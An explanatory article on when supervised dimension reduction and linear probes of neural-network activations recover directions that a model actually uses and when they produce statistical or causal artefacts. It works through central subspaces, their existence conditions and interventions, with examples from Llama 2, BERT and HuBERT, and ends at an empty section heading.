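# When supervised dimension reduction recovers a model's concept directions and when it invents them

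## Activations, labels and what it means to recover a direction

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One common approach is to choose a human concept, collect inputs and label each one with the concept's value, such as the year a person was born or whether a film review is favourable. Researchers then record the numbers that the network computes for each input and calculate which combinations of those numbers best predict the label. Statisticians call this supervised dimension reduction, because it uses the labels to reduce thousands of numbers to a few. Researchers often present the result as the model's "sentiment direction" or "birth-year direction". Some of these directions correspond to something the network computes with and others are products of the formula, the sample or the choice of labels, but the calculation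 looks the same in both cases.

### From a name to a direction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of $p$ numbers for each token, which the next layer takes as input. An activation, written $H$, is the list at one layer and one position for one input. In Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, $p$ ranges from 4,096 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest.

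*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates the whole procedure with these models. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 through the model and saved the activation at the last token of each name. This gives a table with one row per person and $p$ columns. The label, $Y$, is the person's year of death.

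Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, instead asked Llama 2 when people were born and used its answers as labels, right or wrong. When the model is wrong, its answer and the true birth year give different values of $Y$, and so possibly different directions.

A direction is a vector $u$ of $p$ numbers, scaled to length one. The projection of an activation onto it is a single number that measures how far $H$ lies along $u$:

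$$u \cdot H = u_1H_1 + u_2H_2 + \dots + u_pH_p$$

In two dimensions, if $H = (2, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection of $H$ onto $u$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$.

A linear probe is a direction with a scale and an offset attached. It predicts the label as

$$\hat{Y} = b + w \cdot H$$

where $w$ holds $p$ weights and $b$ is a constant. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on a training portion of the data plus a penalty on large weights. Dividing $w$ by its length turns it into a direction. For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression does the same job. A cruder recipe skips the fitting altogether: average the activations of the positive inputs, average those of the negative inputs, and subtract. It is still in use on large commercial models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in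 a Large Language Model*, built emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much this way, comparing average activations over stories about one emotion with the average over stories about the others.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe explained 78.5 per cent of the variance in year of death for the smallest Llama 2 model (an $R^2$ of 0.785) and 83.5 per cent for the largest, measured on people left out of the fitting. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network hardly changed these figures. Year of death is therefore decodable from Llama 2, which means that a fitted function can predict it from activations, whether or not Llama 2 uses the information.

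*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the year-of-death analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, computed from which words tend to occur near which. The paper represents each name by the average of its words' vectors, without a network processing the name. These averages predict year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57, against 0.78 for the smallest Llama 2 model. The paper also found that knowing a person's century is enough to predict the year almost perfectly on this dataset, which spans nearly 2,800 years, and that within a century none of the representations put people in any meaningful order. This evidence suggests that the "year-of-death direction" is mostly a direction for centuries.

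Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that interpreting a probe score requires knowing the floor, which is the score simple inputs already achieve, and the ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows. In one test, Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, then shifted the data so that they carried less information about a hidden quantity. The probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had got worse. The probe's score was 78 per cent of the way from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82 per cent after it.

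### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. Searching for directions makes most sense if the hypothesis is true. Early support came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper on toy models by Elhage and colleagues. The survey counts two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

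The survey lists many supporting cases, including sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, but also some exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Several models represent the numbers they add as points on a spiral. One recurrent network (an older design that reads its input one step at a time) uses nested shells to store a token's position.

How much these counterexamples matter depends on how one states the hypothesis. The circle refutes the claim that all the features a network uses are directions. The weaker claim that some of them are is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the awkward feature wasn't one of those meant. Lee and colleagues prefer each claim to name one model, one layer, one feature and one body of data. Naming the feature matters because the result can depend on how the feature is defined. In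 a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when researchers labelled each piece as black or white, but 99 per cent when they labelled the same pieces as belonging to the player or the opponent.

The circle of weekdays is much less of a problem for methods that estimate a subspace, the flat space that several directions span, than for methods that look for a single direction. The circle lies in a plane, so two directions carry the day of the week even though no single direction runs from Monday through to Sunday. Subspace methods can therefore assume less than the hypothesis asserts.

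### Four ways to change an activation

A probe reads an activation without changing it. To test whether a direction affects the network's output, researchers overwrite part of an activation during a run and let the remaining layers compute from the changed version. The two-number activation above is enough to illustrate the four main ways of doing this.

Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. Since $(2, 1)$ has a projection of 2 on $u$, ablation subtracts $2u = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. Some researchers set the projection to its average over a dataset instead of to zero. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Ablating a single sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of one model's above-chance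 accuracy at classifying film reviews.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation. Adding $3u$ moves $(2, 1)$ to $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a gushing review while they added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the continuations became increasingly hostile. But the same vector can have no effect on some inputs and push others the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model and found steering more reliable where the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the direction. Braun attributes the unreliability to the fact that, for many behaviours, a straight line is too poor an approximation to how the model represents them.

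An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the source, records its projection on $u$, and then runs the base with its projection replaced by that value. For example, a source activation of $(5, 0)$ has a projection of 3, so the base $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2.6, 1.8)$. This changes the base only along $u$. If $u$ carries sentiment, the base is a positive review and the source is a negative one, the model's predicted sentiment for the base should turn negative. The network produces the new value along $u$ for at least one input, which may not be true of a value reached by steering with an arbitrary multiple of $u$.

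*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction instead of taking it from a probe. The researcher begins with a hypothesis about which variable the network computes. The hypothesis implies a correct output for every interchange between a base and a source. The algorithm performs the interchange on many pairs, using one direction or several, as the researcher chooses. It then adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the implied ones more often. The network's weights stay fixed.

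Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two hidden neurons and computes the logical AND of two inputs, and its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. On inputs $(0, 1)$ it correctly gives a negative output, meaning "false". Suppose we replace the first neuron's value with its value from a run on $(1, 1)$. If that neuron held the first input, the network would behave as though both inputs were 1 and answer "true", but the output is about $-0.26$, which still means "false". Doing the interchange along a direction tilted 20 degrees from the first axis gives the right answer for this pair and every other, so the network does represent the first input, but along a direction that doesn't line up with a single neuron.

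### Two meanings of "recover"

When a paper reports that it has recovered a model's sentiment direction, the claim may mean that the estimate matches the directions that carry the label in the population, that is, across all inputs of the kind sampled. Or it may mean that the network uses those directions to produce its output, though readers tend to assume it means both.

Lee and colleagues call the two representation formation and representation use, and complain that the literature conflates them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinction by asking what each method is meant to measure, which is decodability for a probe and an effect for an intervention. In their example, a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because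 some concept from an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal.

Tigges and colleagues found that logistic regression and DAS gave similar directions in GPT-2 small (a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical), and that the two were about equally good at telling positive words from negative ones. In the larger Pythia-1.4b, on real film reviews, an interchange along the DAS direction flipped the model's verdict 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent along the logistic-regression direction. The test favours DAS, which trains on the effect being measured, and the similarity and flip rates come from different models. Even so, a direction that reads sentiment well seems to have been mediocre at changing it.

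Each meaning of recovery has its own kind of failure. A statistical artefact is an estimated direction that lies outside the central subspace, the smallest subspace that carries all the information in $H$ about $Y$. Such artefacts arise most easily when there is too little data. With 200 people and 4,096 numbers for each, a linear formula can generally match every person's year of death exactly, even after the years are shuffled among them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) identifies the high dimension of activations as a source of spurious correlations for a similar reason.

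A causal artefact is a direction that truly predicts the label but lies outside the used subspace, the smallest set of directions on which the network's later computation depends. For example, one coordinate of $H$ might hold the network's estimate of a person's century, and another a leftover trace of old-fashioned spelling in the name. The trace improves the prediction of the year, so a good estimator should find it, and more data will only confirm it. But if no later layer uses that coordinate, changing it has no effect on the network's output.

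Some disappointing directions fit neither description. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the possibility that a model has a separate direction for membership of each country and nothing else about location. A probe could add these directions up, weighting each by its country's latitude, and predict latitude fairly well. The resulting direction would lie inside the span of directions that the network uses, so it wouldn't be a causal artefact as defined here. But the network would represent only countries, and the probe would have learned their latitudes from the labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark kept whole countries out of the training data, the probes got worse but stayed clearly better than chance, which they took as weak evidence against this possibility. Barenholtz ran a harsher test by keeping out whole continents, and every representation, including Llama 2's, did worse than guessing the average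 coordinates of the missing continent.

### The chain of inference

Getting from a table of activations and labels to a claim about a network takes three steps.

1. From the sample to the population estimate. Would the same formula give about the same direction if the researcher had unlimited data? This turns on the number of examples, the noise in them and any penalty on the weights.
2. From the population estimate to the central subspace. Unlimited data doesn't help a formula that aims at the wrong thing. A difference of averages, for instance, finds nothing when a concept changes only how widely activations scatter.
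3. From the central subspace to the used subspace. The directions may carry the label perfectly well and still play no part in what the network does next.

Statistical artefacts come in at the first two steps and causal artefacts at the third.

Sufficient dimension reduction belongs to the second step. *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) traces this branch of statistics to Ker-Chau Li's work in 1991 and R. Dennis Cook's later that decade. Li and Cook wanted to replace a long list of predictors with a few linear combinations that lose no information about a response, without assuming a particular form for the relation between predictors and response. An interpretability researcher has the same problem, with activations as the predictors and a concept label as the response, including when the activations for weekdays form a circle.

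No method that uses only activations and labels can establish the third step, that the model's later layers use the direction, because the data contain nothing about those layers. Two networks could produce identical activations and labels but use different directions afterward. We would need their weights or an intervention to tell them apart.

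## The smallest subspace that carries a label, and when it is unique

Different probes for the same concept often return different directions, and more than one may predict the label well. The central subspace gives a standard for judging these directions that doesn't depend on the probe. However, it doesn't exist for some labels and some sets of activations.

### Sufficient subspaces

Put $k$ directions into the columns of a matrix $B$, so that $B^{\top}H$ lists the activation's $k$ projections. The directions span a sufficient subspace if

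$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp H \mid B^{\top}H$$

which means that $Y$ is independent of $H$ given $B^{\top}H$. Once we know the $k$ projections, the rest of the activation doesn't change the probability of any value of the label.

Suppose $H$ has three coordinates and the probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-(h_1+h_2)})$. The line through $(1,1,0)$ is sufficient, because the probability depends only on $h_1+h_2$. Every plane that contains this line is also sufficient, and so is the whole space. The line through $(1,0,0)$ is not sufficient, because although $h_1$ helps predict the label, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together can predict it better.

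The central subspace is the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, provided that this intersection is itself sufficient. Its dimension is called the structural dimension. In the example, the central subspace is the line through $(1,1,0)$, so the structural dimension is 1. When the structural dimension is 2, any two directions that span the plane describe it equally well. An estimator has to return one particular pair, but a researcher who names each vector separately is adding an interpretation that the definition doesn't support.

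### The mean of a label and its whole distribution

Many probes predict only the average value of the label given $H$. *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression* (Cook and Li, 2002) defines a smaller target for them. A subspace carries the mean if $E(Y \mid H)$ depends on $H$ only through its projection onto that subspace. The central mean subspace is the intersection of all subspaces that carry the mean, again provided that the intersection also carries it. It lies inside the central subspace, because a subspace that carries the whole distribution also carries the mean.

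For example, let $Y$ be the year a model gives for someone's birth, measured in centuries from some starting date. Suppose that $h_1$ holds the model's best guess and $h_2$ its uncertainty, so that

$$Y = h_1 + h_2\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise independent of $H$. The mean of $Y$ is $h_1$, so the central mean subspace is the first axis. The spread depends on $h_2$, so the central subspace is the plane of both. Ridge regression on the year aims at the mean and would miss the uncertainty direction even with unlimited data. Tang and Allen (2026), in *RECAP*, make the same complaint about a method for calibrating statistical tests, which groups simulations by their average score and so can miss parameters that affect only the variance or the tails.

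The central mean subspace also depends on the scale of the label. Replacing $Y$ with $e^Y$ changes the mean to $e^{h_1 + h_2^2/2}$, which depends on both coordinates, so the central mean subspace grows from a line to a plane. The central subspace stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling. A coarser label, such as "born before 1800", can shrink it but can't add a direction, as Chiaromonte and Cook (1997) prove in *On Foundations of Regression Graphics*.

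For a yes-or-no label coded as 0 and 1, the two subspaces coincide. The mean is then the probability of a positive label:

$$E(Y \mid H) = P(Y=1 \mid H)$$

The mean of a label coded 0 or 1 determines its whole distribution, so any subspace that carries the mean is sufficient. This doesn't hold for three categories coded 0, 1 and 2, since a mean of 1 could come from a label that is always 1 or from one that is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Giving each category its own 0-or-1 variable fixes the problem, because the means of those variables are the category probabilities.

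### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix $A$. No information is lost, and the label's probability depends on the same projections as before. But the directions that produce those projections change:

$$b^{\top}H = b^{\top}A^{-1}(AH) = \left((A^{-1})^{\top}b\right)^{\top}(AH)$$

A direction $b$ in a sufficient subspace for $H$ therefore becomes $(A^{-1})^{\top}b$ for $AH$. This holds for every sufficient subspace, so multiplying the central subspace for $H$ by $(A^{-1})^{\top}$ gives the central subspace for $AH$. The structural dimension stays the same, but the angles between directions generally change.

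Let one concept depend on $h_1+h_2$ and another on $h_1-h_2$. Their directions, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. Now multiply the second coordinate by 10. The inverse transpose divides the second entry of each direction by 10, which gives $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, and the cosine rises to 0.98. Both projections are exactly the same numbers as before, for every input. If the next layer begins by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ would also leave the network's output unchanged. (Many transformers normalise activations first, so this swap isn't available there for every $A$.)

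The cosine between two concept directions therefore depends partly on the coordinates the network uses to store its activations, so it isn't good evidence by itself that the concepts are related or separate. The correlation between the two projections over a dataset is safer because it doesn't change under any invertible $A$. But it measures something different, since two concepts can be correlated simply because they tend to occur together in the data.

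The same rule applies inside many estimators, which first standardise the activations so that every direction has variance 1, then find directions for the standardised version. These directions must be multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, to give directions for the original activations (Dong, Soale and Power, 2022, *A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression*).

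### A label with no central subspace

Let $H$ be uniform on the circle $h_1^2+h_2^2=1$, and let

$$P(Y=1 \mid H) = h_1^2$$

The first axis is sufficient because $h_1$ gives the probability. The second is also sufficient because the probability equals $1-h_2^2$. The two axes meet only at the origin, and projecting an activation onto the origin removes all information about it. The origin would therefore be sufficient only if the label were independent of $H$, but here the label's probability ranges from 0 to 1 depending on $H$. So there are two equally small sufficient subspaces and no central subspace.

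Other lines don't carry the label. For example, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same projection onto the diagonal, but a positive label is certain at the first and impossible at the second. An estimator would therefore be right to return either axis, but not the diagonal.

Chiaromonte and Cook use this circle, with a continuous response, and then extend the example to a sphere in three dimensions. If the probability is again $h_1^2$, the first axis is the only sufficient line. But the plane of $h_2$ and $h_3$ is also sufficient, since $h_1^2 = 1-h_2^2-h_3^2$, and it doesn't contain the first axis. A researcher could correctly identify the unique smallest sufficient subspace, delete it from every activation and still predict the label just as well as before.

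The standard guarantee rules out such shapes. Cook proved a series of existence results in the 1990s, and Chiaromonte and Cook generalise two of them. If $H$ has a density and its support, the region where activations can occur, is convex, then the central subspace exists for every label. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

The proof is easiest to follow in a square. Suppose each axis is sufficient. Then the label's probability depends only on $h_1$, so moving vertically doesn't change it, and only on $h_2$, so moving horizontally doesn't change it either. A vertical move and a horizontal one can connect any two points in the square, so the probability is the same everywhere and the label is independent of $H$. On the circle, moves that keep $h_1$ or $h_2$ fixed only lead to mirror images, such as from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.6, -0.8)$, so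 most points can't be reached from a given starting point.

*Successive direction extraction for estimating the central subspace in a multiple-index regression* (Yin, Li and Cook, 2008) replaced convexity with a weaker matching condition. Roughly, the region can have any shape in which moves of this kind can still connect two points.

A density whose support has an edge of zero volume does not guarantee uniqueness in general, although Portier and Delyon (2011) go further and argue in *Test function* that it does. For example, activations might form two square clusters, one with both coordinates between 0 and 1 and the other with both between 4 and 5, with the cluster as the label. The edges have no area, as the theorem requires, but either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone identifies the cluster. Each axis is therefore sufficient, but their intersection is only the origin, which carries no information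 about the label. The proof covers the support with small balls and shows that the intersection is sufficient within each ball. That is true here, but the label's probability still differs between clusters.

The clusters matter for interpretability because researchers tend to choose concepts that a model separates cleanly. If a gap separates positive from negative activations, many directions classify them perfectly, and the label gives no reason to prefer one over another.

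### Why activations strain the conditions

Statisticians have mostly treated the existence of a central subspace as a technicality. *Dimension Reduction with Categorical Predictors* (2002), for example, assumes one throughout because the conditions for its existence cover a broad range of applications. That assumption is harder to justify for network activations than for most data.

Some activations obey exact linear constraints. Layer normalisation, a standard step in many transformers, subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from each of them, so that they sum to zero. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data* (Park, Park and Ahn, 2025) proves a result about proportions, such as the shares of different bacteria in a sample, which sum to one. For such data, the intersection of the sufficient subspaces is zero, whatever the label. We can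 delete any one coordinate without losing information, since the others determine it. Each deletion leaves a sufficient subspace, and no nonzero direction lies in all of them. The same argument works for coordinates that sum to zero.

With three such coordinates, $h_1 = -h_2-h_3$, so the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,-1)$ give the same projection for every activation, even though their cosine similarity is 0. Chiaromonte and Cook recommend restricting the analysis to the subspace that the data occupy. Here that means removing each direction's component along $(1,1,1)$, which turns both into $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$.

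Normalisation also fixes the activation's length, so the activation lies on a sphere. The earlier problem on the sphere arose because the label depended on $h_1^2$, which the other coordinates determine. If the probability of a positive label instead rises steadily with $h_1$, the other coordinates give the size of $h_1$ but not its sign, and the first axis is the central subspace. Recording activations before the normalisation step avoids both constraints.

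Assuming that activations have a density is an idealisation. Text is discrete, so a language model can produce only a countable set of activations, and almost every direction gives each of them a different projection. The projection therefore identifies the activation, which makes a single random direction sufficient for any label, although no practical decoder could exploit this. The theory is useful only if we treat the activations as a sample from a smooth distribution or limit the decoder to simple functions, such as linear ones.

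Near-constraints cause a milder problem. Suppose a label depends on $h_1$, which has variance 1, and an independent coordinate $h_2$ has variance 0.0001. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are 45 degrees apart, but their projections have a correlation of 0.99995. The central subspace exists and is the first axis, but telling the two directions apart would take a lot of data. Covariance matrices of activations are often close to singular, so they have many directions like $h_2$.

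The smallest subspace can also depend on what else the researcher measures. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives an example in which the direction $(1,1)$ carries the response when two predictors are the only data, but $(1,0)$ is enough once a second data source is available. The lines spanned by these directions meet only at the origin. The same could happen with activations from several layers or token positions, since the directions needed from one depend on the information available in the others.

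### Two noisy copies of one label

Networks may also store a concept more than once. If two coordinates are exact copies, either one carries the label, and so does any weighted average of them. If the copies are noisy, the central subspace can be unique and still misleading about the network.

Let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

$$H_1 = Y + e_1, \qquad H_2 = Y + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise with variances 0.01 and 0.04. Activations can fall anywhere in the plane, which is convex, so the central subspace exists. The log odds of a positive label follow from Bayes' rule:

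$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid H)}{P(Y=0 \mid H)} = \frac{h_1}{0.01} + \frac{h_2}{0.04} - 62.5 = 100h_1 + 25h_2 - 62.5$$

The label's probability depends only on $4h_1+h_2$, so the central subspace is the line spanned by $(4,1)$. The weights are 4 to 1 because the first copy's noise has a quarter of the second's variance.

The central subspace is the same line whichever copy the network's later layers use. If they use only the first copy, the used subspace is the first axis, 14 degrees from the central subspace. If they use only the second, the used subspace is the second axis, and the angle grows to about 76 degrees. A network could reasonably use only the second copy, since it classifies 99.4 per cent of inputs correctly on its own.

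An interchange intervention along $(4,1)$ could then fail. If the base activation is $(0,0)$ and the source is $(1,1)$, replacing the base's projection with the source's moves the base to about $(1.18, 0.29)$. A network that uses the second copy and outputs "yes" above 0.5 would still output "no". Something similar may explain why the logistic-regression direction in Tigges and colleagues' experiment classified sentiment well but seldom flipped the model's output, although the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

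The label can also be predicted from what lies outside a sufficient subspace. If we delete each activation's component along $(4,1)$, the remaining projection onto $(1,-4)$ still classifies 96.9 per cent of inputs correctly, even though it adds no information about the label once the deleted component is known. Deleting the component along $(1,1)$ does remove the label, because it leaves only $h_1-h_2$, which equals $e_1-e_2$ and carries no information about it. Yet the projections onto $(4,1)$ and $(1,1)$ can both be used to classify inputs almost without error.

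### Five estimators on text and speech

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested how often this kind of ambiguity arises in two older and fairly small trained networks, the language model BERT (2018) and the speech model HuBERT (2021).

Four measures, each based on a linear classifier, assess a concept's estimated subspace. Retention is the accuracy in predicting the concept from the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy in predicting it from what remains of the activation after the subspace is removed. Purity is the error rate in predicting a second concept from the subspace, and interference is the error rate in predicting that second concept from the remainder. A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. The accuracy on the full activation and the accuracy of always guessing the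 most common class set the limits of these measures.

The study compares five estimators:

- Multinomial logistic regression extends logistic regression to several classes and takes the span of the fitted weights.
- Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions in which the class averages differ most relative to the spread within classes.
- Centroid principal component analysis takes the span of the class averages.
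- The covariance method takes the span of the covariances between the activations and the classes.
- LEACE, a concept-erasure method, starts from the same covariances but standardises the activations first.

Random directions provide a baseline. Naowarat and colleagues estimated each subspace on one portion of the data, trained the classifiers on a second and measured accuracy on a third.

For BERT, they used short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions, and took one activation for each text. The gender results, in per cent, were:

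| Estimator | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Centroid principal components | 99.2 | 58.2 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 |

Accuracy in predicting gender is 99.1 per cent from the full activation and 53.5 per cent from guessing. Judged by retention, all five estimators succeeded equally well. But removing the logistic-regression subspace left gender almost as easy to predict as before, while removing the LEACE subspace brought accuracy close to guessing. The estimators had therefore found different subspaces, each sufficient to predict gender. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT's representation of gender is redundant, and that claims about a concept's geometry may hold for one high-retention subspace and fail for another.

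Two noisy copies would produce the same pattern, with logistic regression's direction corresponding to $(4,1)$ and the covariance method's to $(1,1)$. The result doesn't prove that BERT's activations lack a central subspace for gender, because the two-copy example has one and still allows several directions with nearly perfect accuracy. High retention is weaker than sufficiency because it only requires a subspace to support accurate classification, while sufficiency requires it to preserve every difference in the label's probability.

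Removing profession also affected gender more than removing gender affected profession. Removing the LEACE subspace for gender, which has one dimension, raised the error in predicting profession from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent. Removing the LEACE subspace for profession, which has many more dimensions, raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. Removing logistic regression's profession subspace caused no comparable rise in gender error, but profession could still be decoded 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for LEACE. Whether gender and profession look separate in BERT therefore depends on the estimator and on which concept the researcher removes.

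For HuBERT, the concepts were the speech sound at each moment (39 classes) and the speaker's identity. The same sound classes appeared in all three portions of the data. The full activation gave 87.8 per cent accuracy on the sounds. LEACE retained 82.6 per cent accuracy and leaked 29.6 per cent, while logistic regression retained 87.0 per cent and leaked 85.6 per cent.

The researchers estimated the speaker subspace from 40 people, then trained and tested the classifiers on 40 others. LEACE's retention was 48.9 per cent, against 79.9 for the full activation, and its leakage was 54.4 per cent, against 2.7 for guessing. When they used the same speakers for all three steps, leakage fell to the level of guessing. The directions that distinguish one group of 40 voices evidently don't include all those that distinguish another. Speaker identity is a different label for each group, so it can have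 a different central subspace.

Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped, but less than the thirtyfold increase in speakers might suggest. The table gives LEACE results as percentages, with purity and interference measured on speech sounds.

| Speakers | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
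| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Leakage approaches chance level only when the subspace takes up most of HuBERT's 768 dimensions. By 700 dimensions, a classifier can read speech sounds from the "speaker subspace" almost as well as from the full activation, where the error rate is 12.2 per cent. A subspace that large contains the speaker's identity mainly because it contains nearly all the information in the activation.

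## When a label's subspace lies inside the subspace the network uses

The central subspace describes a label and a set of activations, so it can include directions that the network's later layers ignore. It can't include such directions if the label depends on the activation only through the network's output. The proof is short, but its conditions often don't hold for language models.

### The used subspace

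Suppose the remaining layers compute a function $F(H)$ from the activation. The used subspace, $U$, is the smallest subspace for which

$$F(h) = g(P_U h) \quad \text{for every vector } h$$

where $P_U h$ is the projection of $h$ onto $U$ and $g$ can be any function. For example, if activations have three coordinates and $F(h) = \max(0,\, 3h_1 - h_2)$, then $U$ is the line through $(3,-1,0)$. Changing $h_3$ has no effect on the output, and neither does moving along $(1,3,0)$.

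$U$ depends only on the weights of the later layers, so it stays the same when a researcher collects different texts or asks about a different concept. The central subspace may change in either case.

$U$ also exists for every network, because a researcher can feed the later layers any vector. The earlier argument about combining moves in a square therefore applies whatever shape the data have.

### Labels from the model's output

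Let the label satisfy

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp H \mid F(H)$$

so that once we know the output, the activation says nothing more about the label. This is true if the label is a function of the output, such as whether the model's most likely answer is "yes". It is also true if the model samples its answer with random numbers unrelated to $H$, or if a grader sees only the answer. A grader who also reads the question may break the condition, because $H$ can carry information about the question that the answer doesn't reveal.

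Under this condition,

$$P(Y=y \mid H) = P(Y=y \mid F(H)) = P(Y=y \mid g(P_U H))$$

The first equality holds by the condition on the label, and the second by the definition of $U$. The last expression depends on $H$ only through $P_U H$, so $U$ is a sufficient subspace. The central subspace is the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, so it lies inside $U$.

If the aim is to learn what Llama 2 uses, this is a reason to prefer Heinzerling and Inui's labels, which were Llama 2's own answers about birth years, to the true years.

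The result requires the central subspace to exist. In the earlier circle example, where either axis is sufficient, suppose the later layers compute $h_1^2$ and the model answers "yes" with that probability. Then $U$ is the first axis, but an estimator could correctly return the second, even though the labels came from the network.

### Labels from the world

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the network output $h_1$, so the used subspace $U$ is the first axis. Suppose a dataset's label is positive when $h_1+h_2>0$. The central subspace for this label is the line through $(1,1)$, which is 45 degrees from $U$.

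A probe along $(1,1)$ would predict the label perfectly, while the sign of the network's output matches it only 75 per cent of the time. $h_2$ contains information about the label that the network doesn't use. If we relabel each input by the sign of the output, the label depends only on $h_1$ and the central subspace becomes the first axis.

A more accurate network can have a larger gap. In the earlier example of two noisy copies, a network that uses only the noisier copy is almost always right, yet the gap is about 76 degrees. Relabelling the inputs with the network's answers changes 0.6 per cent of the labels and closes the gap. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, about six labels would change, so an estimator might give nearly the same result with either set of labels.

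A label from the world may still have a central subspace inside $U$, if all the information $H$ contains about the label happens to lie there. But we can't tell whether it does from the activations and labels alone.

### Information that travels around the activation

The proof assumes that $H$ determines the output. In a transformer, the activation at one layer and one token position rarely does. Later layers also use activations at other positions. When the model generates a long answer, the new tokens can also use what the layers before $H$ computed at the same position as $H$.

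The output can be written as $F(H, C)$, where $C$ holds everything that reaches the output without passing through $H$. The used subspace $U$ is now the smallest one that carries the effect of $H$ for every fixed value of $C$. Suppose the output is $h_1 + c$, where $c$ is a copy of $h_2$ stored at another position. Changing $h_2$ while holding $c$ fixed doesn't change the output, so $U$ is the first axis. But on every real input $c = h_2$, so the output equals $h_1 + h_2$. If we label inputs by the sign of the output, the central subspace is the line through $(1,1)$. The angle between this line and $U$ is again 45 degrees, but here the label comes from the model's own output.

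Joshi and colleagues' refusal example shows this difficulty. They distinguish the probability of refusal given that the activation is $h$ from the probability of refusal when a researcher sets it to $h$. In the copying example, observing a high $h_2$ is evidence of a high $c$, but raising $h_2$ has no effect.

Containment still holds if $C$ is independent of $H$ given $P_U H$. This is a strong assumption for positions in the same text, which tend to share a topic, a style and a set of names. The alternative is to let $H$ include all positions at one layer, so every route to the output passes through it. With 100 tokens and 4,096 numbers for each, $H$ then has 409,600 coordinates.

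Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, illustrate how much the position can matter with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimated how adding a "green" direction at each position would change the probability that the model answers "green". The effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the final position, where the model produces its answer. This is one prompt, but a researcher who recorded only the activation at the final position would have missed the position with the larger effect.

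### When every direction has some effect

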